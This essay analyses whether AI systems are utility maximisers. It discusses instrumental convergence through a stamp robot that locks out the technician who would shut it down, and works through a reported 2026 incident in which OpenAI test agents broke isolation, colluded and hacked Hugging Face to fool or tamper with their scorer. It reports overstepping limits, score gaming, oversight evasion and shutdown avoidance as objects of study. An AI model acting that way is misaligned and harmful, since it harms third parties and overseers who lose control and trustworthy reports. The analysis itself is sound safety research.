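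In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to a value function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Targets raise the numbers and obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the action with the higher number. They argue that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

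They also tested what the numbers measure. Each step in training lost the network 0.1 points, so a score that matched the reward would favour short routes. They set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote most of each route into the network's memory, stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose number was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes because they usually connect first. It therefore behaves as if it were minimising length, although nothing in its path channels represents length.

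This network comes closer to the mechanistic reading than the language model does, because it has a partial model of outcomes and a comparison that drives its actions. It is doubtful, though, that the scores it compares are utilities. The winning score reflects how quickly and strongly a path grew, and every completed path ends with a box on a target, so the network is comparing routes rather than better and worse outcomes. A clearer test would need a network trained on targets of unequal worth. If the scores followed the worth of each target, and swapping them sent the box to the other target, it would be much easier to defend calling them utilities.

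The researchers probed GPT-OSS-20B for the distance to the goal, the nearest thing to a score that they looked for, since closer positions are better. Their best probe was off by 2.7 steps on average, which is too coarse to tell a good move from a bad one, because a single move changes the distance by only one step. The probe also estimates the distance only from the agent's current position, whereas a maximiser would need a score for each position it could move to.

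Researchers have fitted utilities to language models' choices, but Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's ranking of outcomes had no detectable effect on how hard it worked to achieve them. So even if a number inside the model matched the ranking perfectly, and changing it reversed the model's answers to forced choices, the number might not influence anything else the model does. To find out, an experimenter would also have to change the number while the model was writing an essay for a prize, and see whether the essay got better or worse.

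## What the two meanings imply for arguments about goal-directed AI

Most people who ask whether an AI is a utility maximiser want to predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tested, especially once it is more capable than its supervisors. The classic argument that such an AI would be dangerous has three steps:

1. Sufficiently capable systems become consistent, so they behave as if they maximised expected utility.
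2. A consistent system has a fixed goal about the world.
3. Almost any such goal gives the system reasons to gain resources, and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.

If the goal also conflicts with what people want, and the system is capable enough to get its way, people lose control of it.

### Which reading each step needs

The first step is a claim about behaviour, so it needs only the Platonic reading. Thornley's objection about incomplete preferences and Grace's case for a pressure of unknown strength both concern this step. *Math for AI safety* gives another reason to expect AI to look like a maximiser. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, so training has an explicit objective.

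The second step doesn't follow from the first on either reading, because the clockwork twitcher is consistent but has no goal about the world. Someone defending the second step on the Platonic reading has to show that a single short utility function, defined over things in the world, keeps fitting the system's behaviour as circumstances change. On the mechanistic reading, they have to find a part of the system that represents the goal and show that it governs behaviour on more than one kind of task.

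The third step is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a robot whose goal is to collect stamps has ten days and collects 6 a day. A technician may come at the end of the fifth day to switch it off.

| What the robot does | Stamps after ten days |
|---|---|
| Collects throughout, and no technician comes | 60 |
| Spends two days acquiring a second robot, then both collect | 96 |
| Collects until the technician switches it off | 30 |
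| Spends one day locking the technician out, then collects | 54 |

A robot whose goal was to collect bottle caps would rank these options in the same order, which is why the argument applies to almost any goal. A technician who came to change the stamp-collecting robot's goal to bottle caps would also leave it with only 30 stamps, so it has the same reason to keep that technician out.

The result still depends on the utility function. If only the first day's stamps count, acquiring a second robot is a waste of time. If utility stops rising at 20 stamps, all four options are equally good, and a robot that is sure of its count has no reason to lock anyone out. The second robot is also worth acquiring only if more than four days remain, since with T days left, 12(T − 2) must be more than 6T.

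The robot doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. If "maximises stamps" correctly describes its choices about technicians, it will lock the technician out, even if it is a lookup table. But it is hard to know whether the description extends to technicians when every test so far has been about trading stamps. Someone who has read an explicit maximiser's code can work out what it will do, while someone who has only a record of its trades has to guess. So an AI doesn't need to be a maximiser in the mechanistic sense to be dangerous, but evidence about its mechanism would make a forecast of danger much more reliable.

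### Expected utility as a law

Yudkowsky treats expected utility as a law that any effective system approximates, much as thermodynamics limits every engine, whether or not its builders know the theory. He and Ngo debated this view in a written dialogue in 2021. Yudkowsky described what he calls consequentialism as navigating a path through time to a destination. In his view, a system uses expected utility whenever it gives relative weights to possible futures when planning, even if it doesn't consciously put numbers on outcomes.

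Ngo replied that people often don't see their concepts as a means of reaching a destination. An instinct not to kill, for example, doesn't feel like a plan, although evolution produced it. Yudkowsky answered that people merely lack insight into their own consequentialism. Ngo then argued that evolution fitted this consequentialism to a different environment, and that it would carry over to a new one only if the two were very similar or if people could reflect on it. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and that simple patterns can carry over to only weakly similar situations. He considered the Apollo space programme much deeper evidence for utility than anything in economics, since evolution never selected anyone for reaching the moon.

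This goes beyond the Platonic reading. A description of behaviour can't explain why the behaviour carries over to new situations, so Yudkowsky appeals to a small structure inside the large system. That is a mechanistic claim, though a weaker one than saying the system stores a utility function. Researchers can look for such structures. The Sokoban network's rule for extending paths is one, since it also works on larger boards. But that rule only finds routes, so an ability can generalise without a general goal behind it. The same doubt applies to the Apollo programme, because many people with different aims worked on it.

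Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far to trust an abstraction. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. Deep learning had since produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments about recursive self-improvement had been sound, but something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant, and that without this premise, an argument that is correct about the abstraction is incorrect as a forecast. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should state such premises explicitly.

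The classic argument for goal-directed AI is missing the same premise. Every theorem about expected utility could be true even if an AI's training text, instructions and reward quirks explain most of what it does.

This comes from Ngo's more general doubt that we can learn much about real systems from the limit of ideal intelligence. Physicists have an exact equation for momentum, but nobody can write down a simple equation that gives an animal's evolutionary fitness from its basic traits. Biologists still need the concept of fitness, but it isn't clear that "perfect fitness" means anything. If intelligence is more like fitness than like momentum, a theorem about perfectly rational agents may describe a limit that no real system approaches.

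Some theorists who study ideal agents deny that this is the crux. They can accept that intelligence is like fitness and still want a theory of it, as biologists wanted a theory of evolution. Some of their work, such as logical induction, also aims to replace the ideal with something a limited reasoner can achieve. In the 2021 dialogue, Nate Soares identified a different key disagreement, over whether there will be a fairly long period in which AI isn't yet dangerous but people can study it and learn to align it. Such a period could keep disaster unlikely even if the ideal is right about the most capable systems, but without one, showing that today's systems are messy offers little comfort.

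### Outer loops, rewards and services

The blogger nostalgebraist objects to the second step. In the classic picture, a mind has an outer loop that serves a fixed goal, and everything else it can do, including reflecting on its own values, happens inside that loop. Nostalgebraist asks why a capable mind should have this structure, when people use the same abilities to question and revise their goals. A stamp-collecting robot with such a loop might be able to write a good essay on whether stamps are worth collecting, but it would do so only if the essay brought in more stamps.

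Omohundro would reply that a system with a goal has a reason to protect it from revision. That is true if the goal already overrides the system's other considerations, but nostalgebraist asks why any goal should. A system whose aims compete, or that can be persuaded to drop them, might not protect any of them consistently.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which *Math for AI safety* cites, rejects the common view that reinforcement learning installs the outer loop, with reward as the goal. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, which makes the computations that preceded a high reward more likely to occur again. The network need not represent the reward, let alone pursue it. It may instead pursue something that accompanied reward during training. Langosco and colleagues, whom *Math for AI safety* also cites, trained an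 agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end.

Turner's point is that a system trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Some trained systems might still want reward, or something close to it. A network might learn to work out how its performance will be scored and act to score well, since that would have led to high reward across many different training tasks. Experiments are needed to find out whether any network has done so. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which implies that nobody has one yet.

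Eric Drexler questions whether highly capable AI has to be a unified agent. He proposes a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One of the services would be developing new services. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, without any one system pursuing a goal across all of them. The third step is much weaker when applied to such services, because a translation service whose task ends with the document gains little from acquiring a second computer that will be ready next week.

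Drexler's proposal describes a way people could build AI, but it can't guarantee that they will build it that way. Companies now sell agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, and the longer a task lasts, the more time an agent has to benefit from extra resources. Separate services might also combine to pursue a goal that nobody assigned to any of them.

### Preferences without machinery

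In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules and incentives for people whose preferences are unknown. They compare themselves to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how brains produce choices. They offer three views of what an AI's preferences are.

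On the literal view, an AI system's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the metaphorical view, they summarise its stable choices and need not describe anything inside it. On the normative view, maximising one's preferences is a benchmark for coherent agency, and strong AI systems that compete in markets should come to meet it.

The metaphorical view uses the Platonic reading as a description, and the normative view uses it as a standard. The normative view also includes a forecast, the same one that begins the classic argument. The literal view describes a cause in training rather than a part of the system, though it sounds mechanistic. It leaves open whether training reinforced a desire for coins or a habit of running to the far end.

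In the simplest version of the model, the best action for the human is a number θ, and the AI prefers an action that is higher by b, its bias. The AI's utility for an action a is −(a − θ − b)². If θ is 0.5 and b is 0.2, it chooses 0.7. A designer who knows the bias can add a reward of −2ba, which here is −0.4a. The AI then chooses 0.5, the best action for the human, although its own preferences haven't changed.

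The designer usually doesn't know the AI's bias, and a capable AI can pretend to be less capable in a test. Bergemann and colleagues study what a designer can achieve by testing an AI and then deciding which actions to permit. In their example, if more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if she had known both capability and bias from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help, and her best option is to permit the same actions whatever the results.

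These results are useful to someone who accepts only the Platonic reading, because they require only that the AI respond to incentives in a stable way, though that is a substantial assumption. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, promising a model an outcome it preferred had no detectable effect on its work, so the designer's rewards would have to take some other form, such as changes to the weights during training or limits on what the AI can do. Bergemann and colleagues also say that their analysis usually has to be conditional on the AI's instructions, and a preference that lasts for only one prompt is far from the fixed goal in the second step.

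### Goals as predictions

The other model of an agent in *Math for AI safety*, the active predictor, has no separate utility function. It has a goal distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. It chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[-\log g(x_t)\right]-\sum_t I_{\pi}(z_t;x_t)$$

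Here $x_t$ is the observation at step t and $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is how surprising the agent expects its observations to be under its goal distribution. For example, a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The second sum is the information the agent expects its observations to give about the hidden state.

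Suppose the goal distribution assigns 90% probability to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. Warmth then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and cold has a surprise of 3.32 bits. The creature can spend the night in one of two huts. The first feels warm 80% of the time, purely at random. The second feels warm only if its stove works, which is 50% likely.

| Hut | Expected surprise | Information gained | Expected free energy |
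|---|---|---|---|
| Warm 80% of the time, at random | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Warm only if the stove works | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |

The active predictor chooses the hut with the uncertain stove, because finding out about the stove is worth something to it. An agent that only minimised expected surprise would choose the first hut. That agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with the utility function

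$$u=\sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

*Math for AI safety* notes that the translation also works the other way, since any bounded utility function over observations can be written as log g plus a constant. Describing an AI as a predictor therefore doesn't make it safer. If more robots or heaters would make its preferred observations more likely, it has the same reason to acquire them as the equivalent maximiser does. Its goal also concerns observations rather than the world, so it has a reason to use a delusion box if it can. The translation relates two mathematical descriptions, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, matches how a trained network works.

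Ngo's *On Goal-Models* proposes that agents have goal-models, which are like world-models except that they represent how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow, because they assign a number to every possible world but usually depend on simple features, such as how much of each good someone consumes. Goal-models are local but deep. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how every part of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or what chance of the first would be worth a given chance of the second. The continuity and completeness axioms require answers to such questions, but Ngo thinks they may be the wrong questions to ask.

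On this account, an agent close to its goal mainly steers. A rocket fixed on a target, for example, keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. An agent far from its goal, such as a student who hopes to run a large company one day, has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people make these choices by steering too, towards an idea of who they are. This gives nostalgebraist's question an unusual answer. There may be an outer loop, but it maintains the agent's identity rather than some state of the wider world.

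Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing exactly what a world-model is. A commenter described a real system with some of these features, the decision transformer, which is a network trained to predict records of behaviour, such as games. To make it act, a programmer enters a win as the game's eventual outcome and has the network predict the player's next move. The network has no utility function and may not be able to output the probability of a win, but it often plays reasonably well.

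A program that predicts winners' moves also makes errors that a maximiser wouldn't. Suppose half the recorded games are by experts, who always play a risky opening and win 80% of the time, and half are by novices, who always play a safe opening and win 20% of the time. Suppose also that the safe opening is better for everyone, and would raise the experts' wins to 90%. Of the games that ended in a win, 80% began with the risky opening, so the program will choose that opening 80% of the time. The risky opening is associated with winning only because experts play it, and it lowers the program's chance of a win. Such a program can be goal-directed enough to be useful or harmful and still fit the ideal of a maximiser badly.

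### The attack on Hugging Face

We can apply these ideas to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face's systems.

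METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (July 2026) had offered a simpler explanation, comparing the AI to a genie that takes a wish literally. The AI was told to get as high a score as possible, and it inferred that it could get the answers from Hugging Face's servers.

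The review gives good reasons to revise this. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They thought they couldn't use these answers, because they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about it. But OpenAI was not checking their records in this way, and they could have passed by submitting the answers.

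The evidence is more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that include their written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain credentials and shared infrastructure.

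The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer is still hard to dismiss, because it explains so much of what they did, including the effort they put into a problem they had already solved.

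### What each reading makes of it

On the Platonic reading, an observer looks for a utility function that makes the agents' choices reasonable, given what they believed. "Get a passing score" fits their choices well. It explains why they kept working after they had the answers, and why one leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no sign that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. Wijk and colleagues note that this coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running.

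It is less clear whose score the agents were pursuing. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this focus on collective efforts over individual goals and by what he called "rational sacrifice". Suppose an agent estimates that it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. An agent pursuing only its own score would refuse, because it would lose 0.02 expected passes, while an agent pursuing the total score would accept, because the others would gain 3.

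But many of the volunteers thought they had nothing to lose. Some had already seen a forbidden answer and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. An agent that expects to fail gives up nothing by helping, so even a slight inclination to help would be enough to make it volunteer. Sacrifices by agents that still expected to pass would be much better evidence of a collective goal.

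The group might be the better candidate for a maximiser, in the sense of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. It had coordinators and a division of labour, and it reached some milestones that the investigators doubt a single agent could have. It also duplicated work and had internal conflicts, so "maximises the group's passes" describes it only roughly.

On the mechanistic reading, the transcripts are better evidence than behaviour alone. A language model's written reasoning is part of the process that produces its actions, since each new word depends on what the model has already written. In the transcripts, agents describe possible outcomes, compare them and then act, which looks like an informal version of what an explicit maximiser does. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were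 inclined to help their peers.

A model's written reasons may leave out what determined its choice. A researcher could check by editing the reasoning partway through and seeing whether the action changes, or by looking for a representation of the score in the network's activity. The investigators could not run the main model, an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. So nobody has shown that anything in these networks scored outcomes, or that the same internal goal would be active on a different kind of task.

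Commentators have interpreted the incident in several ways. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* classifies the motivation as "score-seeking", as distinct from scheming, in which an AI hides its true aims throughout development to pursue them in the long run. This is compatible with Turner's argument that training might produce a score-seeker but that we can't assume it has. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says the agents behaved exactly as people had predicted, on more levels at once than he had thought possible. A reader of investigator Ajeya Cotra's personal account in Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that.

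The reader's explanation applies the third step of the classic argument to a temporary goal. The agents acquired credentials, access to other people's computers and private data because these seemed useful for passing a test. They could do this without a fixed goal about the world, provided the task lasted long enough for the resources to be worth acquiring, just as the stamp robot needs more than four days. Some of the agents had budgets that allowed them to run for many days.

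This helps the classic argument by showing that an AI can be unsafe even if the argument's second step fails. But it also weakens the argument, because if score-seeking in a badly designed test is enough to produce such conduct, the conduct is little evidence that the agents had lasting goals.

The case also provides little evidence about resistance to change. A large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know, so most had no chance to resist. Some of the remaining agents noticed they had lost access to Hugging Face and either waited or reported it to the others. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

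### Why the conduct is dangerous on either reading

Hugging Face lost control of private data, and that harm is the same whether the agents contained a utility function, imitated the persistence of human hackers or followed habits reinforced in training. Scattered errors can also do serious damage when the system making them holds someone else's credentials, and *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that such errors will make up a larger share of a model's failures on longer tasks. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* argues that the same kind of motivation would carry a risk of losing control if the models were more capable. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is a personal judgement, but it doesn't depend on any claim about explicit maximisers.

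Some precautions therefore don't depend on what produces an agent's behaviour either. Hugging Face stopped the remaining agents on July 13 by cutting off their access, which would have worked equally well if the agents had been lookup tables. Limits on what an agent can reach and how long it can run unsupervised are also precautions of this kind, as long as the agent can't get around them.

The mechanism matters more for deciding whether a fix will last. If the agents attacked because impossible tasks led them to look for ways around the scorer, removing those tasks may prevent most such incidents. If training has given them a general drive to obtain high scores, they may look for ways around the next scorer too, even when the task is possible but difficult. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants further work to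 establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
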